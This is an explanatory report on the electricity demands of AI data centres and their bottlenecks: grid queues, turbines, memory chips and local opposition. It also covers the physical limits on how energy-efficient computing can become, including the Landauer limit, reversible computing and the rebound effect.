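Many AI companies say a shortage of electricity is already limiting them, even though the world still has plenty of fuel. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a special report for the IEA, gives the most detailed account of how much power data centres use and what delays new ones.

### How much power data centres use

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. Use at data centres that specialize in AI grew by 50 per cent. The IEA's central projection for all data centres in 2030 is 950 TWh, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity, which implies growth of about 14 per cent a year from 2025. Averaged over the year, these totals are equivalent to 55 gigawatts (GW) in 2025 and 108 GW in 2030.

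Other forecasts give much larger numbers of gigawatts, mostly because they measure capacity rather than average power use. The technology advisory firm Gartner (2026) puts data centres' power demand at 104 GW in 2025, but its figure of 447 TWh for the same year works out at an average of 51 GW. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) explains that the larger number is peak capacity. Likewise, Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, while the IEA's figures imply that AI-focused sites drew about 18 GW on average.

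The IEA expects these AI-focused sites to use about 465 TWh of electricity in 2030, three times as much as in 2025. Their use would grow by roughly 25 per cent a year, half the 2025 rate. Energy per AI task is falling fast, but people are giving AI many more tasks, including ones that need more computing. If operations per joule kept improving by 40 per cent a year across all these sites, their computing would multiply by about 16 in five years (3 × 1.4⁵), or by about 1.7 each year. Computing could therefore keep growing exponentially even under the IEA's fairly cautious projection, though more slowly than it does now.

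The agency hardly changed its central projection between 2025 and 2026, although investment rose sharply. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend 75 per cent more in 2026. Spencer and Singh explain that physical bottlenecks and limits on finance will prevent much of this spending from quickly producing working data centres.

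### What new data centres wait for

Developers can usually build a data centre in one to two years, but they often wait longer for the power infrastructure it needs. In the table, the figure for transmission lines comes from a 2025 IEA report, and the other figures come from Spencer and Singh.

| What the project needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | 5–10 years in many places |
| New transmission lines | 4–8 years in advanced economies |
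| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Output from a new memory-chip factory | About 2 years |

Before a grid operator connects a large new user, it simulates how power would flow during peak demand. Any line or substation that would overload has to be upgraded before the user can connect. American operators generally study requests in the order they arrive and charge little for a place in the queue. Developers therefore request connections at several sites when they intend to build at one, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). When a project drops out, the operator may have to repeat the studies for those behind it. New power stations go through a similar process, and their median wait for a connection rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

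In Texas, large users, mainly data centres, were requesting 63 gigawatts (GW) of power in December 2024 and more than 230 GW by January 2026. The state's record demand is about 85 GW. Most of these projects will not be built. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the Uptime Institute expects developers to complete half of the proposed projects above 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned power, so only a quarter of the planned power will ever be in use. The requests show that grid operators are overwhelmed, but they are poor evidence of how much power AI needs.

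Transmission lines are slow to build because they cross many properties and jurisdictions, and any owner or government along the route can object. American utilities also have little recent practice at building. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, blames about 25 years of little growth in demand (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are needed at every new connection and when utilities replace old equipment.

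AI is only one reason for the shortage of gas turbines. Worldwide orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025, but nearly 60 per cent of the market was outside the United States, and few other countries have many new data centres. American buyers ordered about 54 GW, and only a tenth of that was clearly meant to power data centres directly. Manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year. Bousso reports in *US AI boom faces electric shock* that executives at Siemens Energy and GE Vernova, two of the largest manufacturers, said they were sold out for years to come.

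The supply of memory chips limits AI at least as tightly as electricity does. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which takes three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that manufacturers can make enough high-bandwidth memory for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027.

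Local opposition can stop a project that has everything else it needs. In the second quarter of 2025, it blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion. On 3 November 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Developers can't easily build far from voters because they want to be near customers and workers. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, counts 21 large AI data centres that American developers are building. All but two are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

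Some of the opposition is about electricity bills. Arshad describes a study of four American grids by Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University, who estimated that the growth of data centres required $8.25 billion of infrastructure in 2025, of which the data centres paid only 38 per cent. But rising demand doesn't always raise prices, because it can spread a grid's fixed costs over more sales. Ostrovsky points out that electricity prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

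### Power stations beside data centres

A company that can't wait for the grid to supply enough electricity can generate its own. When Elon Musk's company xAI opened its first large data centre in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines. It later got a larger grid connection. By early 2026, developers had plans for more than 75 GW of on-site gas power, almost all of it in the United States. Google was also looking into solar-powered data centres in space.

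A data centre that runs on its own gas turbines instead of the grid needs more turbines than it takes to meet its demand. A gas turbine is available only 85 to 95 per cent of the time, because it breaks down and needs maintenance. Data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows about five minutes without it each year. A grid gets close to this by sharing hundreds of power stations among millions of users, but a site that generates all its own power needs spare turbines.

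Suppose a site needs 1 GW and uses 100 MW turbines, each available 95 per cent of the time and failing independently of the others. With exactly ten turbines, all ten run only 0.95¹⁰ = 60 per cent of the time. With N turbines, the probability that at least ten are running is

P = Σ C(N, k) × 0.95ᵏ × 0.05ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k turbines from N.

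| Turbines installed | Extra capacity | Time below full power per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 3,500 hours |
| 13 | 30% | 27 hours |
| 14 | 40% | 4 hours |
| 15 | 50% | 28 minutes |
| 16 | 60% | 3 minutes |

Spencer and Singh estimate that on-site gas needs 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the site's demand, so that spare turbines can replace any that fail. Less reliable turbines need more spares. A gas pipeline failure would stop every turbine at once, including the spares, so some sites also need tanks of liquid fuel.

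The extra turbines make the electricity expensive. At 85 per cent availability, it costs about $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. Turbines also respond too slowly to the jumps in demand that can occur when thousands of AI chips start a task together. One group of AI servers went from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical on-site turbine takes about a minute to change its output by half its capacity, so batteries have to cover the difference.

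On-site generation also makes the turbine shortage worse, because a site with its own plant needs more turbines than it would on a shared grid. Satellite images covering 50 GW of these projects showed that builders had not started on three-quarters of the capacity by February 2026. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030, enough for 9 to 20 GW of demand. In the United States, that would cover only 6 to 13 per cent of the growth in data-centre capacity.

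### Is power the main limit?

Many people in the industry think so. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has said that every future data centre will be "power-limited", and Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50 to 60 per cent of data-centre projects to miss their developers' timelines. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, has committed to supply 78 GW of data centres but has only 36 GW of new generating capacity on the way, according to ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb*.

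Gartner (2024) predicted that a lack of power would constrain 40 per cent of existing AI data centres by 2027. In June 2026 the firm warned that power was already constraining AI capacity and that grids would be unable to supply all the data centres companies want to build. But it also raised its forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030 to more than 1,200 TWh, from the 980 TWh it had expected seven months earlier (Gartner, 2025). It predicted that growth in their electricity use would speed up from about 16 per cent in 2025 to 26 per cent in 2026. If power is limiting data centres, it is not yet preventing their growth from speeding up.

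The insurance broker Howden calculated that the power used by American data centres has grown by 19 per cent a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2 per cent. Demand is therefore growing about ten times as fast as supply. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* misreported this as demand being ten times supply. Data centres took about 5 per cent of grid capacity in 2025. At 19 per cent growth, they would need another 0.95 per cent of capacity in a year, less than half of what the grid adds. At these rates, they would need everything the grid adds once their share reached 2/19, or 10.5 per cent, in about 2030. Other users need some of the new capacity too, so competition for it would start earlier. Howden's figures are a reasonable warning about the end of the decade, but they don't show that the grid has already run out of capacity.

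Epoch AI takes the opposite view, most directly in a December 2025 newsletter that called power less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky gives the main reason: companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. The IEA's figures support this. They put the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its chips, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or about $9,000 a year over five years. Electricity for one kilowatt costs about $530 a year from cheap grid power at $60 per megawatt-hour, and $1,750 from expensive on-site gas at $200. Switching from grid to gas therefore adds about $1,200 a year, or 13 per cent, to the total. Leaving a finished site idle for a year would waste $9,000 of equipment per kilowatt, about seven years of the extra electricity cost.

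Much of the existing grid is also idle most of the time, because utilities build it for the few hours of highest demand. In 2024, 42 per cent of the capacity in Texas went unused for half the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 per cent, all of it at peak times, which is equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours a year. Mother Jones (2025) quotes a higher figure, about 100 GW, for what the country could add without building anything. Ostrovsky admits that data centres would already be cutting their peak use if it were easy. Owners don't want to interrupt work on such expensive chips, and grid operators need proof that a site will reduce its demand when asked.

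Epoch AI is right that AI companies can pay, but money doesn't always get them electricity. A company can't buy a better place in a first-come, first-served queue for grid connections, which is why Works in Progress proposes auctioning places. Wholesale prices can also be too low to justify new plants. Power in Texas sold for $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour, while new gas plants need $78 to $100 to be worth building. AI companies could easily afford that, but higher market prices would also raise everyone else's bills. They can avoid this by signing long contracts directly with new power plants, though these plants still need turbines and grid connections.

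Memory prices also suggest that power is not the only limit on AI. If data centres could not get power for the chips they had, they would eventually buy fewer chips, and suppliers' stocks would grow. Instead, memory stocks shrank to three weeks' supply and prices rose sharply. Some companies lack power at particular sites, but worldwide the industry was still installing chips about as fast as manufacturers could make them. Power could become the tighter limit when new memory factories open in late 2027 or 2028.

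Together, these bottlenecks probably delay growth to 2030 by less than two years. The IEA's most optimistic case in 2025 assumed that suppliers and governments would overcome the bottlenecks. It projected that data centres would use about 1,250 TWh of electricity in 2030, three times as much as in 2024. Growing at 14 per cent a year, electricity use in the central projection would reach that level in 2032. This two-year gap overstates the effect of the bottlenecks because the optimistic case also assumes stronger demand for AI.

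Both views have supporters who stand to gain from them. Companies that sell gas, turbines and pipelines benefit from a power shortage. The Information reports that EQT, the largest American gas producer, agreed to supply a proposed plant in Pennsylvania that could power up to 4.4 GW of AI computing. Gartner sells advice and Howden sells insurance, and worried clients buy more of both. AI companies can use the threat of a shortage to ask for faster permits, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it argued that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028. But they also have reason to play down the risk of delays when raising money from investors. Varun Sivaram, who praised the 100 GW estimate in Mother Jones, was launching a company to help data centres adjust their demand. These interests are a good reason to rely more on measured use and construction than on announcements, though they don't make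 any of the claims false.

### China has power but fewer chips

If electricity were the main limit on AI, China should be far ahead. It connected 429 GW of new power plants in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted by the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83 per cent of this. Even if they delivered only a sixth of their capacity on average, they would supply about 60 GW, slightly more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

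The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) estimates that the United States nevertheless had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei uses its own chips there, and American export controls keep Chinese companies from freely buying the best foreign ones. So far, access to chips has mattered more than access to power. If Chinese chipmakers caught up, China's lead in electricity would matter much more, and a five-year wait for a grid connection would put American companies at a much greater disadvantage.

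### How long can the largest sites keep doubling?

American developers are still adding power quickly. The OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026 and about 0.8 GW by November. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single site doubles every ten months. It can't keep growing that fast for long, because total power use by data centres is growing far more slowly.

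A 1 GW site that doubled its power every ten months would reach 55 GW, the average power of all data centres in 2025, after log₂(55) = 5.8 doublings, or just under five years. At that rate, the largest site would grow 2.3-fold a year. If total power use grew 1.14-fold a year, the largest site's share would double every year, from about 1.7 per cent now to more than 10 per cent in 2029 and 100 per cent in late 2032. Long before then, either the largest site would have to grow more slowly or total power use would have to grow much faster.

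Present plans suggest that the slowdown may come soon. Counting planned expansion, the largest site Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should have about 2.3 GW of computing equipment by the second quarter of 2028. The record was about 1.04 GW in November 2026. If it kept doubling every ten months, it would reach roughly 3.6 GW by that quarter, but the planned growth amounts to doubling about every 16 months. However, Epoch AI counts planned sites only once construction has started, so a project that begins in 2027 could still beat these plans.

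Developers can also train a model at several sites at once. Google DeepMind has done so, and Epoch AI has described how a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart could share a 10 GW training run. The largest power station in the United States has a capacity of about 7 GW, so a run of that size would be hard to supply in one place. Splitting the run lets a company use smaller grid connections in many regions, but the total power it needs stays the same.

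The IEA's total of 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2030, an average of 53 GW, makes the highest forecasts for that year hard to reach. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities fund, forecasts that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 GW. It also considers more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide plausible by 2030. Epoch AI says that AI now uses about equal amounts of power for training, experiments and serving users. If that stayed true, all training worldwide would have about 18 GW to share in 2030. A 4 GW run would fit easily, but a 16 GW run would leave only about 2 GW for other developers' training while it lasted.

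## How much more computing can be had from each joule?

A company that can't get more power for a data centre can still do more computing there by installing chips that use less energy per operation. For most of its history, computing grew mainly this way. ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US Army unveiled in 1946, drew about 150 kilowatts to do 5,000 additions a second, or 30 joules for each addition. An Nvidia H100 can do 1.4 trillion operations per joule, half of them multiplications.

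### Koomey's law

In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) measured each computer's efficiency by dividing the number of computations it could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. Between 1946 and 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years, a roughly trillionfold gain. People now call this trend Koomey's law.

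Computations per joule doubled every 1.35 years in the vacuum-tube era, long before microchips. Designers wanted faster and more reliable machines, so they used smaller tubes and lower currents, which also saved energy. The speed of personal computers later doubled about as often as their efficiency, so a new machine did far more than an old one on much the same power. Their total electricity use therefore depended mostly on how many there were, and that number doubled about every three years between 1980 and 2008.

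The energy efficiency of computing has grown more slowly since 2000 than the long-run average suggests. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey analysed the years after 2000 separately and found that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years. At that rate, efficiency grows 14-fold in ten years, compared with 83-fold at the old rate.

### Why smaller transistors saved energy

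A chip stores and passes on bits by charging and discharging its transistors and the wires between them. Each charge or discharge uses energy proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance (how much charge the parts hold per volt) and V is the supply voltage.

In 1974 Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without changing how it behaves. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, they divided every dimension and every voltage by the same factor κ. Capacitance then also falls by a factor of κ, so the energy per switch falls by κ³. The transistor switches κ times faster, so its power falls by κ². Since its area also shrinks by κ², a square millimetre of chip gives off no more heat than before. They built transistors five times smaller than the standard ones, and their currents closely matched the prediction.

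For decades chipmakers followed these rules, which engineers call Dennard scaling. In a typical generation, according to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022), dimensions, voltage and capacitance each fell to 0.7 times their previous values. Energy per switch fell to 0.7³, or about 0.34, of its previous value, so a joule could power almost three times as many switches. One such generation every 2.4 years is enough to produce Koomey's long-run trend.

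The rules only work while the voltage keeps falling, and the threshold, the voltage at which a transistor turns on, has to fall with it. Dennard and colleagues had already noticed that this was a problem, because a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and it leaks more as the threshold falls. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts makes the leakage ten times larger, because electrons have the same thermal energy however small the transistor is. Thresholds in the 1970s were so high that this hardly mattered for most circuits.

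Horowitz, Alon and colleagues reported in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that supply voltages had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation. In roughly the decade before that generation, the voltage had dropped from 5 volts to about 1.3, which cut the square of the voltage by a factor of 15. In the more than twenty years since that generation, it has fallen only to about 0.7 volts, which cuts the square by a factor of 3.4.

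Designers found other ways to save energy. A circuit that runs more slowly needs less energy per operation, so two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less energy. Specialized chips also avoid much of the overhead of general-purpose processors. AI chips use both methods, with thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel. They also use shorter numbers, and halving the number of bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the efficiency of AI chips is growing by 40 per cent a year, which is slower than Koomey's original trend but faster than the rate he found for computers after 2000.

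Improving cooling, networks and other equipment offers a smaller gain. Chips account for about 40 per cent of the power used in AI data centres, according to another Epoch AI estimate. Even if everything else used no power, computing per joule would rise only 2.5-fold.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that takes an amount of heat

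E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin (about 27°C), erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses this figure as a benchmark for learning machines.

On Earth, cooling the computer saves no energy overall, although it seems from the formula that it would. A computer at a tenth of room temperature releases a tenth of the heat, but even a perfect refrigerator uses exactly as much energy as this saves.

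The limit in FLOP depends on how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and produces one, so it loses about 8 bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. On that assumption, the limit of 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule becomes 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Chips now reach about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for an improvement of about 3.5 million times.

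Ten erasures per operation is a generous assumption, because real circuits produce and discard many intermediate bits. If each operation erased 100 bits, the limit would be ten times lower, but chips improving at 40 per cent a year would reach it only about seven years sooner.

### A lower ceiling for present chips

Present chips will stop improving long before they come near the Landauer limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far the current technology can go. CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in nearly all processors. They left out leakage, which they expect to be small in future transistors, and added up the energy for switching transistors and charging wires:

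energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The ranges below are their assumptions for an ideal chip that works with 4-bit numbers. The middle values are geometric means.

| Quantity | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| N, transistors switched and wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F |
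| L, average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

With the middle values, the transistors use about 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which together allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges many times and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their figure is lower because in most draws one of the two energies is well above its middle value and makes up most of the total.

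An operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much energy as one on 4-bit numbers, so the limit for 16-bit operations is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so energy efficiency could still improve by a factor of about 207, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five in either direction.

Reliability is one reason this ceiling is so far below what the Landauer limit allows. If a transistor separated 0 from 1 by only kT ln 2, random thermal motion would constantly flip it, so the middle value for Q is about 60 times the Landauer limit. Another reason is that each operation takes hundreds of switches.

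Wires may be harder to improve than transistors. The capacitance of a metre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, since it depends mostly on the wire's shape and surroundings, not its size. Engineers can shorten the wires by packing transistors closer together, but they also have to connect more transistors.

The estimate is optimistic in one respect, because it covers only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. Fetching a bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80 picojoules, more than 100 times what the H100 uses for one operation. Chips spread this energy over many operations by reusing each number they fetch, which some AI tasks allow much more than others.

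### How long the gains could last

At a growth rate of 40 per cent a year, a gain of G takes ln(G) / ln(1.4) years. The last column shows how long the same gain would take if efficiency doubled only every 2.7 years, the rate that Ho and colleagues cite for graphics processors working with 32-bit numbers.

| Ceiling | Gain left | Counted from | Years at 40% a year | Years if doubling takes 2.7 years |
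|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present chip technology | 207 times | H100, launched in 2022 | 16 | 21 |
| Landauer limit, ten erasures per operation | 3.5 million times | about 10¹³ FLOP per joule in 2025 | 45 | 59 |

At the present rate, chips would reach the ceiling for current technology in about 2038. A factor of five either way in the estimate would move that date only to 2033 or 2043. Chips would reach the Landauer limit in about 2070. In *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Anders Sandberg expected computers to reach it in about 2048, but he used Koomey's original, faster trend.

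These dates assume steady growth up to each ceiling, which is unlikely. Designers will use the easy improvements first, so gains will probably slow some years earlier. A new kind of device could also replace CMOS, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

A 200-fold gain would still greatly reduce the electricity cost of computing. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s at peak efficiency needs about 20 gigawatt-hours, which costs $2 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the ceiling, the same run would need about 96 megawatt-hours and cost less than $10,000. Ho and colleagues point out that the cost of electricity would then limit how cheap computing could become, even if the chips were free.

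### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to steps that destroy information. An AND gate, for example, destroys information because three of its four possible input pairs give the same output, 0. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. One such gate leaves its first bit unchanged and flips the second whenever the first is 1, so applying it twice restores both bits.

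Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed in 1973 how to run a whole computation without erasing anything. The computer keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer and then runs the computation backwards, which returns its working memory to its original blank state.

In present chips, switching uses about a million times the Landauer limit, as Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, notes. A chip loses most of this energy because it connects each circuit abruptly to a fixed voltage. Adiabatic circuits raise the voltage gradually and later return the charge to the power supply. If R is the resistance and t the time over which the voltage rises, the loss is

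E = (RC / t) × CV²

An ordinary circuit loses ½CV² at each transition, at any speed. If an adiabatic circuit takes 100 times RC to raise the voltage, it loses only 1 per cent of CV², a fiftieth of the ordinary loss. But to return the charge, it must also reverse the computation that put the charge there. If it erases a bit instead, it loses about CV² at once. Thornton therefore argues that reversible logic can save energy long before chips come near the Landauer limit.

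The main drawback is lower speed. Doubling t halves both the energy per operation and the number of operations per second, so the chip draws a quarter of the power. FirstPrinciples explains that two such chips can do the work of one full-speed chip for half the electricity. At present prices, however, an AI data centre costs about $9,000 a year per kilowatt, compared with about $530 for cheap electricity, so doubling the equipment would add $9,000 to save $265. Slower circuits also leak for longer during each operation, so slowing them beyond some point wastes energy.

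Adiabatic circuits need more hardware too. Most send each signal along a pair of complementary wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices. The power supply has to raise and lower its voltage in several overlapping phases, and losses in the supply can cancel the savings in the circuit. Thornton expects the method to suit highly repetitive calculations, including the arithmetic in accelerator chips, better than the varied work of general-purpose processors.

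Avoiding erasure takes more memory and more steps. In *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) worked out the lowest-energy way to run a long chain of steps when the computer can save only a few intermediate states. With room for S saved states, it can complete up to 2^(S−1) steps without erasing anything. Each extra saved state doubles this maximum but nearly triples the number of operations.

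Erasing occasionally can therefore save energy. Suppose the computer can save four states, a reversible operation takes one unit of energy, and an erasure takes eight. The best schedule then advances four steps with nine reversible operations and one erasure, using 17 units. Erasing the old state after every step would take 4 × (1 + 8) = 36 units.

Even a perfect reversible computer would release some heat because, as Sandberg points out, it must erase bits that noise flips and clear new memory before use. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that a machine that starts with blank memory can record information with almost no heat, but only if the energy used to blank the memory is not counted. The heat released depends on the error rate and on how much new memory the machine needs, so large gains are still possible if hardware becomes very reliable.

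### Reversible chips in 2026

The London company Vaire Computing has come closest to a practical reversible chip. In August 2025 it tested a chip called Ice River, which used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, who works on the project, says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with a built-in power supply that recycles energy.

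Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder. Dividing energy use by 1.41 cuts it by 29 per cent, which fits the figure in Science News. The chip handled data at 500 megahertz, about a quarter of the H100's clock speed.

The result shows that the method works, but it provides little evidence about AI chips. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple, using only adders and shift registers. According to BeBeez, the company said that the result applied only to the resonator, which recycles the energy, and left out significant overheads. Vaire eventually aims to build an AI processor almost 4,000 times as efficient as a conventional one, eeNews Europe reports. That would be well above the ceiling Ho and colleagues estimated for ordinary CMOS.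 The outside engineers Science News interviewed were encouraging but expected the work to take a long time.

Other researchers want to replace electric charge as the carrier of information. In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Loss (2026) proposes logic gates that rotate the spins of single electrons. With the losses he assumes for an existing device, a gate would use about 100 times kT ln 2 at 4 kelvin, and a better design could use less than kT ln 2. Cooling the gates to 4 kelvin from a room temperature of 300 kelvin would multiply the total energy use by 300 / 4 = 75 with an ideal refrigerator, and by considerably more with a real one. The design still looks far more efficient than present transistors in theory, but nobody has built a processor with it.

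### Light and analogue circuits

Two other approaches avoid some of the energy use in the CMOS estimate without making the logic reversible. One is to send data as light through a fibre or a channel on a chip, so there is no wire to charge. Chipmakers have begun to build optical links into network equipment for AI data centres, which saves energy on moving data but not on the arithmetic.

Light can also do arithmetic, because a device that dims a beam by an adjustable amount multiplies two numbers. In 2025 the company Lightmatter reported a photonic processor that ran standard AI models at 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, somewhat fewer than the H100 performs. Much of the energy goes into converting signals between light and electricity, and between analogue and digital form.

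Analogue electronic chips store an AI model's numbers as the conductances of tiny memory cells. When the chip applies voltages to the cells, each resulting current equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and the currents add up where the wires meet. This avoids fetching the numbers from a separate memory, the step that uses the most energy in many AI tasks. IBM reported a chip of this kind in 2023 that performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule on speech recognition. It was much more efficient than digital chips at the time, but the best digital chips now come close by using numbers with very few bits. Analogue chips are also less precise because of noise, and they are harder to reprogram than digital chips.

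### Does greater efficiency save energy?

Energy use per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, according to the IEA, which calls this rate unprecedented in the history of energy. Better chips account for only a factor of about 1.4, so most of the gain must come from software and better use of hardware. If simple AI queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now.

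Yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. If every task had needed a tenth as much energy as a year earlier, these sites would have done about 15 times as much work of the same kind. But people also moved to tasks that use more energy, such as generating video or letting an AI agent work through a problem, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

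A small share of queries can account for most of the energy an AI service uses. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study on Microsoft's website, estimates that recent improvements could cut the energy for answering queries by a factor of 8 to 20. It also finds that total energy use can more than double if 10 per cent of queries need long reasoning. For example, if a long query takes 11 times as much energy as a short one, the total is 0.9 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 times what it would be if every query were short.

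Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* estimates its writer's electricity use over eight weeks of work with AI agents. At the usual rates per chatbot message, his 1,138 prompts would have used about 0.3 kilowatt-hours. Counting everything the agents read and wrote raises the estimate to between 70 and 330 kilowatt-hours, or 1 to 6 a day. An average American household uses 29 kilowatt-hours a day.

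The economist William Stanley Jevons described the same pattern for coal in 1865. He argued that using coal more efficiently led Britain to burn more of it, because efficiency made steam power and iron cheaper. Scottish ironmakers had cut their coal use per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, but the industry's total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Iron output must therefore have grown at least thirtyfold.

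Economists now call extra use that results from an efficiency gain the rebound effect, and measure it as

rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

If an improvement is expected to save 10 units of energy but saves only 6, the rebound is 40 per cent. If the rebound exceeds 100 per cent, energy use rises, as Jevons described. In a 2021 review, Paul Brockway, Steve Sorrell and colleagues found that rebound across whole economies may cancel more than half of the expected savings. Ray Galvin found rebounds above 100 per cent in a 2015 study of computing and electronics.

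Rebound estimates this high usually attribute all growth in computing to efficiency gains. Between 2010 and 2018, data centres did about six times as much computing on 6 per cent more energy. At constant demand, the efficiency gains would have cut their energy use by 82 per cent, so the formula gives a rebound of 107 per cent. But people would have watched more video and bought more smartphones even without these gains, so the true rebound was lower, perhaps much lower.

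For AI, using less electricity per operation can't explain much of the growth. If electricity is 10 per cent of the cost of computing, halving the electricity needed lowers the total cost by only 5 per cent. Buyers would have to double their computing in response to that small saving just to keep electricity use level. Software improvements are a stronger candidate for Jevons's effect because they save chip time as well as electricity, so a tenfold improvement can cut the cost of a task to a tenth. Better models also attract users who would not have wanted the old ones at any price. Ostrovsky explains that larger models and the demand they create have so far outweighed the savings per task.

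### The 2015 forecast that computing would outgrow the world's energy

In 2015 two American industry groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, projected that by about 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produces. They meant the report to win support for research into more efficient chips. The projection multiplied exponential growth in the number of bit operations by the energy per bit of mainstream systems at the time. Other projections in the report assumed less energy per bit and passed the world's energy output later.

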